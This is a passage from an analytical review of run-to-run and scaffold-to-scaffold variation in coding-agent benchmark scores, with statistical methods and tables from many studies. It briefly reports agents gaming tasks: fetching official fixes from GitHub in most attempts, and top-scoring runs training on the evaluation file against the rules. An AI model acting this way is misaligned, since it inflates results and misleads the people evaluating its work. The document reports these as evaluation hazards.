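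Researchers who run a model themselves can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested a mode that keeps the order of the sums fixed. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in the ordinary mode, while every prompt produced just one in the fixed mode, though the model ran about 34% slower. vLLM, another serving program, has a similar mode that is still in beta and off by default (*Batch Invariance*). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that even with a fixed order, changing the type of GPU can change the answer. People who use a model through a provider's API usually have no such control.

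An agent's surroundings vary as well. A test suite can time out on a busy machine in one run and finish in the next.

### How one token changes a trajectory

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated attempts at the same tasks token by token. With the model DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the median pair of attempts first differed at token 5. At temperature 0, the median pair first differed at token 56, still very early in a trajectory of many thousands of tokens.

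In one example, the model Qwen3-32B had to change a class called `Paginator` in the web framework Django. Two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first attempt guessed the file's path, searched only that file, and later inserted the new code where it caused a syntax error. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Every difference stayed in the history, so the two attempts had less and less in common.

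### What ten identical runs look like

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each combination of model and scaffold at two temperatures, the recommended one and 0, which makes 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in total.

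The best and worst of ten identical runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviations, in points, were:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
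| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation, and in four of the six pairs the standard deviation was higher. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a researcher who sets it to 0 for repeatability may end up testing a much weaker agent.

If the score from one run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a two-point gain between single runs is quite ordinary even when nothing has improved. Neither scaffold shortens its history, so these figures don't show whether summarizing it, as the OpenHands condenser does, adds variation.

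The variation also depends on the model and the benchmark. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark, ran several models three times each in OpenHands. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran nine agents three times each on only 65 tasks and found standard deviations from 1.0 to 5.9 points, enough for single runs to reverse the ranking.

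### pass@k and pass^k

A resolve rate of 50% could mean that an agent always solves the same half of the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. Two measures tell these cases apart. For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass. If the agent has attempted a task m times and passed c times, the estimates are:

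- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary resolve rate, averaged over the runs.

Suppose an agent passes a task in 7 of 10 attempts. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 3 have two failures and 21 have two passes. So pass@2 is 1 − 3/45, or 93%, and pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%.

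DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five tries (pass@5), but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

Pass@5 overstates what a user would get unless someone can tell which of the five attempts is correct. Aider's 2024 retry program had to choose an attempt without the hidden tests. A user who wants to leave an agent unattended may care more about pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

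When k is 2, the gap between the two measures is the probability that exactly one of two attempts passes. The average gap over all tasks is the expected flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one of two runs and fail in the other. In Liu and Han's experiments, a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified flipped on reruns, and between 6% and 13% of 445 others. *WatchPoint* (2026), another benchmark of web development, found similar rates at temperature 0, with 11.5% of 980 tasks flipping for one model and 12.7% of 820 for another.

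The flip rate f can also be used to calculate the standard deviation of a score over n tasks, which is about √(f/(2n)) if the attempts are independent. At a flip rate of 13%, that is 1.2 points with 445 tasks and 3.8 points with 45. The score changes by much less than the flip rate because most flips from solved to unsolved are offset by flips from unsolved to solved.

### Comparing two runs task by task

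The best way to compare two agents is to give them the same tasks and look at the ones where they disagree. Suppose that, out of n tasks, b pass only in the first agent's run and c only in the second's. Then:

- the difference in resolve rate is (b − c)/n;
- its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

If two agents each resolve about 70% of the same 445 tasks and disagree on 58 of them, a flip rate of 13%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.7 points. It would be 3.1 points if the agents had attempted two separate sets of 445 tasks, because one set might be easier than the other. Comparing them on the same tasks removes that part of the noise without requiring more runs.

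McNemar's exact test assesses whether chance alone could plausibly explain the difference. It uses only the flips, the tasks that one run solved and the other didn't. If neither agent is better, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did, in either direction. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

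With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, there are about six flips. If all six favour the same agent, the difference is 13 points and p is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. If five favour one agent and one favours the other, the difference is 9 points and p is 0.22. With six flips, the difference is therefore significant only if they all favour the same agent, and with five it isn't significant even then (p = 0.06).

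Liu and Han calculated that, at a flip rate of 14%, a test on 45 tasks would detect a difference only 62% of the time even if every flip favored the same scaffold, because many pairs of runs would have fewer than the six flips needed to detect it. That calculation holds the flip rate fixed, so the difference cannot exceed 14 points. A true gain of 30 points would flip at least 30% of tasks on average and would be easy to detect. But one run on 45 tasks is very unlikely to detect the differences of a few points that separate most scaffolds.

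With 445 tasks and 58 flips, the smallest significant difference is 3.6 points, a split of 37 to 21. But if the true difference were 3.6 points, about half of all comparisons would miss significance by chance. Experiments are usually planned to detect a true difference four times in five, which here requires a difference about 0.84 standard errors larger, or 5 points. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2 points at a flip rate of 14%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose reruns flip only 6% to 8% of these tasks, they could detect a difference of 3.7 points.

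A difference that is significant in one run can lose its significance when a second run is included. In the first run with that model, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode (p = 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons). Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. The 3.6-point gain that Fan and colleagues' largest model made with only bash also comes from one run per setting, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the size of that gain.

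### How many runs a small gain needs

More runs reduce the chance error. To detect a true difference Δ four times in five, when each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, each agent needs about 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)² runs. (The 2.8 combines 1.96 for the significance threshold with 0.84 for the four-in-five chance.) Bjarnason and colleagues' median σ was 1.5 points, which gives:

| True difference | Runs of each agent |
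|---|---:|
| 10 points | 1 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Confirming a one-point gain on SWE-bench Verified would take 36,000 attempts for the two agents together. These numbers depend heavily on σ. If σ is 1.2 points, as a 13% flip rate on 445 tasks implies, confirming a two-point gain takes 6 runs and confirming a one-point gain takes 23.

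When there are several runs, the right analysis is to average each task's results over the runs and then compare the averages task by task. Counting every attempt as a new task would be a mistake, because repeated attempts don't show how the agents would do on other tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce only prediction noise.

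When similar models attempt the same questions, prediction noise, which averaging can reduce, is usually larger than data noise. Wang compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified, and found that data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. Averaging each task over five successive training checkpoints raised that to 3.5. The same may be true of two scaffolds running the same model, though a scaffold that helps greatly on some kinds of task and hurts on others would produce more data noise.

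Some leaderboards already require repeated attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), which makes 445 attempts over its 89 tasks. At the same flip rate, the prediction noise would equal that of one run over 445 tasks, so differences of much less than 5 points would remain doubtful.

### One task, 52 times

A team choosing a scaffold for its own work may have only one task to test it on. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies this case with 584 runs of one machine-learning task. The agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and tries to improve it. The score is the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

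In their main experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three scaffolds (Pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models, 52 times per pairing. The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. When they compared two scaffolds on the same model using the average of three runs each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. By essentially the same formula as above, it would take between 39 and 113 runs of each scaffold to distinguish the two with the widest gap on a given model.

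These numbers are so high partly because each run is a single attempt at the same task. A run of SWE-bench Verified averages 500 attempts, so much of the luck cancels out. The exact figures are specific to this task and to the hosted models used, which may have changed between runs.

Keeping the best of three attempts, as judged on data the agent was allowed to use, still raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the whole range between the pairings. But the team has to check the programs before choosing one, because ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the evaluation file.

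## How much does the score move when only the scaffold is changed?

In published comparisons that keep the model and tasks the same, changing the scaffold moves the score by anywhere from less than one percentage point to nearly 48. Variation between repeated runs is large enough to explain some of these differences, but not all.

### Large differences

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested seven general-purpose scaffolds, which are built for office work and web browsing as well as code. The tasks were 350 GitHub issues in eight language groups. Every scaffold got the same task prompt, time limit and test environment, and ran three times with each of three models. These are the average resolve rates:

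| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |
| Best minus worst, in points | 10.2 | 24.3 | 10.2 |

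Luck can't explain these ranges. At a flip rate of 13%, the scores of seven identical scaffolds tested this way would span more than 3.3 points only about one time in twenty. Hermes Agent also came first, and GenericAgent last, with all three models.

But the two lowest-scoring scaffolds, GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, account for roughly half of the spread. Meta-Harness is a version of GenericAgent that a model rewrote automatically, using feedback from the same 350 tasks. Without these two, the ranges shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. GenericAgent also cost the least with every model, so its low scores may be partly due to its using fewer tokens.

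*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 general work tasks, only some of which involve software. Its score gives partial credit, so it isn't a resolve rate. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, ranged from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode, a gap of 39.2 points.

Goose has no separate tool for reading text files. In 33 of the 261 Qwen attempts that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model called tools that didn't exist, nearly always to read a file. Other models used the shell instead. Even if all 33 attempts would otherwise have earned full marks, the missing tool would explain only about 13 of the 39 points. The two models that ran locally rather than through a provider, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, both did worst in Goose and Nanobot, so part of the gap may come from how these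 two scaffolds communicate with a locally served model.

Liu and Han quote older score differences of 27.4 points across five scaffolds for Claw-SWE-Bench and 23.8 points across six for Harness-Bench. The current versions of both benchmark papers cover seven scaffolds and have different results.

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on nine benchmarks in a standard setup. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the project's results for SWE-agent and its own generalist scaffold on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort resolved 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap is 17 tasks out of 50, which is too large to be explained by chance.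 The paper also cites Epoch AI, which found that the choice of scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Zhang and colleagues then ran their own experiment with three purpose-built scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest scaffold didn't compress the history, retry failed tool calls or check the model's output. The most elaborate one did all of this and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. Switching from the simplest to the most elaborate raised GLM-5.1's average score over two runs from 52.5% to 65.5%, and those of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. These gains are probably real, since the chance error of such a difference is about 2.5 points at a flip rate of 13%. But the researchers deliberately left these features out of the simplest scaffold, so the experiment is weak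 evidence of how much two finished products differ.

Public leaderboards show gaps of a similar size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found GPT-5 listed at 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. This evidence is weaker because leaderboard entries can also differ in effort and other settings.

### Reruns as the yardstick

Liu and Han designed *What Does a Harness Buy?* to test whether changing the scaffold moves the score more than rerunning the same one, a comparison missing from these other studies. They ran Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with seven models on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and with four of those models on the easier tasks too. They reran every model in at least one scaffold, and five of the seven in all three. The agents had no web access, because in earlier runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched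 the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

On the 45 hardest tasks, the agents solved this many in each run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
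| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Averaged over the seven models, the three scaffolds differ by at most 1.5 points, and none of the differences is significant. Each scaffold has the best average with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A single run can easily mislead. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three scaffolds solved 24 in the second.

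The easier tasks allow a more precise comparison. These are the resolve rates, again with one figure per run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

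A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Liu and Han also calculated how large each difference could plausibly be. They call a difference bounded within 5 points if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5, and eight of the twelve comparisons meet this standard. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Liu and Han first set the margin at 10 points and tightened it to 5 after running these tasks, but they publish the intervals, so readers can apply a different margin.

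They also counted how many tasks changed outcome. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same agent, while changing the model flipped 26%. The same pattern appeared in which source files the agents edited. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two runs of one agent scored 0.80, two scaffolds with the same model scored 0.79, and two models in the same scaffold scored 0.74.

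Equal flip rates don't show that two scaffolds are equally good, because most of the flips could favour the same one. The flips are more useful for checking whether each scaffold reliably solves its own set of tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of two scaffolds solved a given task in each of the two runs. In only five of them did the same scaffold solve it both times, which is about what chance would give.

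### The exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, OpenCode trailed Claude Code by 7.9 points and mini-SWE-agent by 9.2. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit. Of those, 33 failed. Excluding tasks on which either scaffold hit a limit reduces the gaps to 3.4 and 4.6 points.

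Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising OpenCode's limit from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. Over two runs with each limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues set the limit to each model's maximum, and OpenCode scored highest of the seven scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B. This independent result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tasks were different.

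With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent instead. It solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 for mini-SWE-agent, a lead of 14 percentage points. This exception is less certain than the other. The difference is the largest among 21 comparisons on those tasks, and chance alone would produce one that large in about one in seven such studies. OpenCode's lead was only 1.8 points on the easier tasks and about 3 points across both sets.

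The effect of turning off the model's reasoning also depended on the scaffold. Without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent but slightly higher in Claude Code and OpenCode.

### Other small differences

Dan and colleagues ran three models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, with one counted attempt per task:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
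|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Inkling's result in Pi is a clear exception. Inkling solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. Kimi K3's gap between the same two scaffolds has a p-value of 0.03, which isn't convincing when the study makes nine such comparisons.

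*BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software written in a specialised programming language, compared Claude Code with GitHub Copilot on 101 tasks, with five runs per task. The difference between the scaffolds was not significant in either of the two comparisons that used the same model, but the difference between models was significant in both comparisons that used the same scaffold.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 152 professional tasks, a third of which call mainly for graphical software. GPT-5.5 fully solved between 19.1% and 24.0% of the tasks in five scaffolds, while fourteen models in one scaffold, OpenClaw, ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%. Three of the five GPT-5.5 scores come from single runs. If 13% of tasks change outcome between two runs of the same agent, five identical scaffolds run once each on this many tasks would show an average gap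 of nearly 5 points between the highest and lowest scores. The repeated runs behind the other two scores would narrow that gap somewhat, but the 4.9-point range for GPT-5.5 could still easily be chance.

The same table contains much larger gaps for other models. GPT-5.4 solved 20.5% in OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex, a difference of about 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 20.4% in Cursor and 13.2% in Claude Code. In both cases, the model scored lower in its own developer's scaffold. The small difference that *Agents' Last Exam* found for GPT-5.5 therefore does not hold for every model it tested.

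### Why do the results disagree?

How much the score moves depends largely on which scaffolds a study compares. In *Harness-Bench*, which covers several kinds, the median spread over the ten models is 2.2 points among the three scaffolds built for coding (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) and 5.8 points among the other four. The main exception to the small spread among coding scaffolds is Kimi K3, which scored 9.5 points lower in Claude Code than in OpenCode. The large gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also come from comparing a coding scaffold with a generalist one.

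General-purpose scaffolds aren't necessarily at a disadvantage, though. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent had the two highest scores with every model in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. In *Harness-Bench*, their averages over all models and tasks were within a point of the three coding scaffolds' averages. The wide ranges come largely from one or two weak scaffolds. Nanobot, for instance, was last with six of the nine models that had gaps under 10 points. A range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so adding one poor scaffold to a study can make scaffolds in general seem to matter more.

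Weaker models seem to be more sensitive to the scaffold. Yao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much its score varied across scaffolds. This is partly because failing badly in one or two scaffolds both lowers a model's average and increases its variation. But the correlation is still −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, the most extreme case. The weakest model also had the widest spread in both *Claw-SWE-Bench* and Dan and colleagues' test.

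Changing the scaffold can also move the scores of strong models. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks involving several languages, reports 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four scaffolds. Claude models do not consistently work best in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Opus 4.7 scored low in it on *Agents' Last Exam*, and Opus 5.5 gained at most a couple of points from it in Liu and Han's tests.

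Run-to-run variation explains only part of the disagreement. *Claw-SWE-Bench* averaged three runs and still found large gaps. *Harness-Bench* ran everything once. If its scores vary as much as a resolve rate does when 13% of tasks change outcome between runs, the highest and lowest scores of seven identical scaffolds would differ by about 4 points on average. The 5-point gaps could therefore be mostly luck, but the 39-point gap is too large for that.

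A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can lower the score far more. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenClaw resolved 19.3% of their tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. Their main comparison used the full adapter design for every scaffold, so an adapter fault that large is unlikely to explain its results. The large gaps in other studies are harder to interpret without a similar check.

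Differences between scaffolds look small when scores are near 100%, and this affects SWE-Bench Pro V2. Kimi K3 failed 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode, which is about 70% more failures in Pi but a gap of only 1.7 points. On the 51 tasks of the Hard selection, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points, compared with 7.5 on the full benchmark. GLM-5.3 still solved almost the same number in each scaffold (43, 44 and 44). High scores don't explain Liu and Han's results, however, because most of their agents solved only 25% to 60% of the hardest tasks, and the scaffolds still showed no consistent order.

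Liu and Han's experiment is the best guide for choosing between established coding scaffolds, because it includes reruns, which most of the other experiments lack. Its results suggest an expected difference of a few points, with a real risk of losing 8 or more if the chosen model works badly with the scaffold, which is a good reason to test the exact pairing before adopting it.

### What about SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider?

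Very little of this evidence concerns the three scaffolds directly. mini-SWE-agent has the best coverage, with seven models in Liu and Han's study and three in Dan and colleagues'. Its results don't apply to the original SWE-agent, which has different tools and shortens its history. The only controlled figures here for SWE-agent itself come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compared it with a generalist scaffold.

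*Agents' Last Exam* tested OpenHands and other scaffolds with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 105 Linux tasks. OpenHands fully solved 9.0% of them, compared with 11.9% to 16.7% for Terminus, Hermes, ForgeCode and Claude Code. Terminus solved only about three more tasks than OpenHands. But on the easiest group of tasks, OpenHands had an average partial-credit score of 31.9, while the others scored between 48.1 and 54.2. The standard deviation of its score over repeated runs was 5 points, so the deficit there is probably real. This result covers one model on professional work. On Vats and Golev's 50 command-line tasks, OpenHands did not fall behind in this way, and scaffolds with the same model differed by at most eight points.

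None of these comparisons includes Aider. *EnvX* ran all three scaffolds with the same models, but it doesn't specify what took the place of Aider's user, so its results can't establish how the three rank either.

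## Can a score be divided between the model and the scaffold?

In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode cost one model about eight points and gained another fourteen, so its contribution to a score is not a fixed number. Statisticians handle this kind of problem with an equation of five terms:

score of model i in scaffold j = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + error

The model effect is the model's average score across all the scaffolds minus the overall mean. The scaffold effect is the scaffold's average score across all the models minus the same mean. The interaction is how far this pairing scores above or below what those two averages predict, apart from error, which is the chance variation that reruns measure. If every interaction were zero, switching scaffolds would change every model's score by the same number of points, and it would make sense to credit part of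 a score to the model and the rest to the scaffold.

### When each model has its own scaffold

Dan and colleagues' main results for SWE-Bench Pro V2 cover eleven models, each run in only one scaffold: three in Claude Code, three in Codex and five in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scores 99.4%, and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent scores 97.5%. Opus 5 is the better model by 1.9 points if the two scaffolds are equally good, but if Claude Code adds five points to any model's score compared with mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K3 is better by 3.1 points.

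Both explanations fit all eleven scores perfectly. Adding any number to Claude Code's effect and subtracting it from the effects of the three models that ran there leaves every predicted score unchanged. More tasks and reruns would measure the 1.9-point gap more precisely but wouldn't help divide it between the model and the scaffold. A better statistical method wouldn't help either, because the competing explanations predict the same scores. The table does support comparisons between models in the same scaffold, such as the 6.2-point gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code.

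Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a general rule based on a graph with a dot for every model and every scaffold, and a line for every pairing that someone has tested. If the lines connect all the dots, the data determine every difference between models and between scaffolds, provided there are no interactions. Dan and colleagues' main results form three unconnected groups. Scores for Opus 5 and one of the GPT models in mini-SWE-agent would connect them. The team did run Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 both in mini-SWE-agent and in the scaffolds made by each model's developer, but those runs were part of its search for faulty tasks in the old version of the benchmark.

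The proviso about interactions matters a lot when a single model joins the islands, because anything peculiar to how that model performs in the new scaffold is then counted as the scaffold's effect on every model. Real leaderboards often have very few models that ran in more than one scaffold. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified has 24 models (counting each effort setting as a separate model) and two scaffolds but only 26 pairings, so just two models ran in both. For USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of 13 models did. Software will still produce separate estimates for models and scaffolds if the analyst supplies assumptions about the likely size of the effects, but Hardy and colleagues warn that getting an estimate is not evidence that the data support it.

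### Two models, two scaffolds

When every model runs in every scaffold, the interaction becomes visible. Bjarnason and colleagues provide an unusually clean case, because each score is the average of ten runs on SWE-bench Verified:

| | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Average | 47.5% | 34.7% | 41.1% |

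Devstral-2 leads by 32.1 points with the nano-agent scaffold. With R2E-Gym it leads by only 0.5 points, which is well within chance error. The average of the two leads is 16.3 points, which is far from the result with either scaffold.

In the equation, the overall mean is 41.05%. The model effect is +8.15 points for Devstral-2 and −8.15 for DeepSWE-preview, and the scaffold effect is +6.4 points for nano-agent and −6.4 for R2E-Gym. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the mean and the two effects add up to 55.6%. The actual score is 63.5%, so the interaction is +7.9 points. In a two-by-two table the interaction has the same size in every cell, with alternating signs, so it is also a quarter of the difference between Devstral-2's leads over DeepSWE-preview in the two scaffolds (32.1 − 0.5 = 31.6, and 31.6 ÷ 4 = 7.9). That 31.6-point difference has a standard error of about 0.8, so chance is very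 unlikely to explain it.

Devstral-2 scores 34.9% in R2E-Gym, but an analyst who ignored interactions between model and scaffold would predict 66.5% from the other three scores. That prediction assumes Devstral-2 would gain the same three points from the move to R2E-Gym as DeepSWE-preview does.

Some interactions between model and scaffold disappear when one measures scores on a different scale. Near 100%, a better scaffold can add only a point or two to a strong model's score, but it might multiply the odds of success by the same factor for every model. Changing the scale can't remove the interaction here, because moving to R2E-Gym helps one model and hurts the other.

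Temperature also changes the gap between the models. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 leads by 43.4 points in nano-agent and by 16.2 in R2E-Gym, mostly because DeepSWE-preview does much worse at that setting. The gap is therefore 0.5, 16.2, 32.1 or 43.4 points, depending on the scaffold and temperature, and each figure is a sound average over ten runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results show no sign that DeepSWE-preview gained a particular advantage in R2E-Gym from being trained there, which might have explained why Devstral-2 loses 28.6 points in that scaffold. DeepSWE-preview is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, which they also tested, so comparing the two models shows how much the training added in each scaffold. At the recommended temperatures, it added 10.5 points in R2E-Gym (23.9% to 34.4%) and 15.0 in nano-agent (16.4% to 31.4%), a scaffold that none of the models had trained in.

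Devstral-2's failures in R2E-Gym are hard to explain. Bjarnason and colleagues limited it to 100 tool calls there, compared with 500 in nano-agent. The lower limit may have cut off some attempts, but they didn't test this. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of the tasks in R2E-Gym on an average attempt, but about 60% at least once in five attempts. It could therefore solve many of the tasks it usually failed, which would fit a technical obstacle better than a lack of ability.

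### Training on one scaffold

Training a model in a particular scaffold is still a plausible cause of interaction between the two in other cases. Developers often improve open models by fine-tuning them on recorded trajectories, from which the models learn the scaffold's tool formats and workflow as well as programming. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) point out in *DCAS* that four major public trajectory collections all come from OpenHands. They compared four fine-tuned models with their two base models on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the fine-tuned models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on OpenHands trajectories, and the other two on data from other sources.

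| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Nebius's score drops 29 points when the scaffold changes from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's score drops 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode can't parse the model's tool-call format, so most of its trajectories contain no action. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code, which assumed a longer context than they had been trained on. The scores above were measured after this was fixed.

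Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because each base model's scores span fewer points than any fine-tuned model's. But the base models had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B, a base model, drops from 29.0% to 8.0% and loses 72% of its successes, while Nebius's fine-tuned model drops 29 points and loses 59% of its successes.

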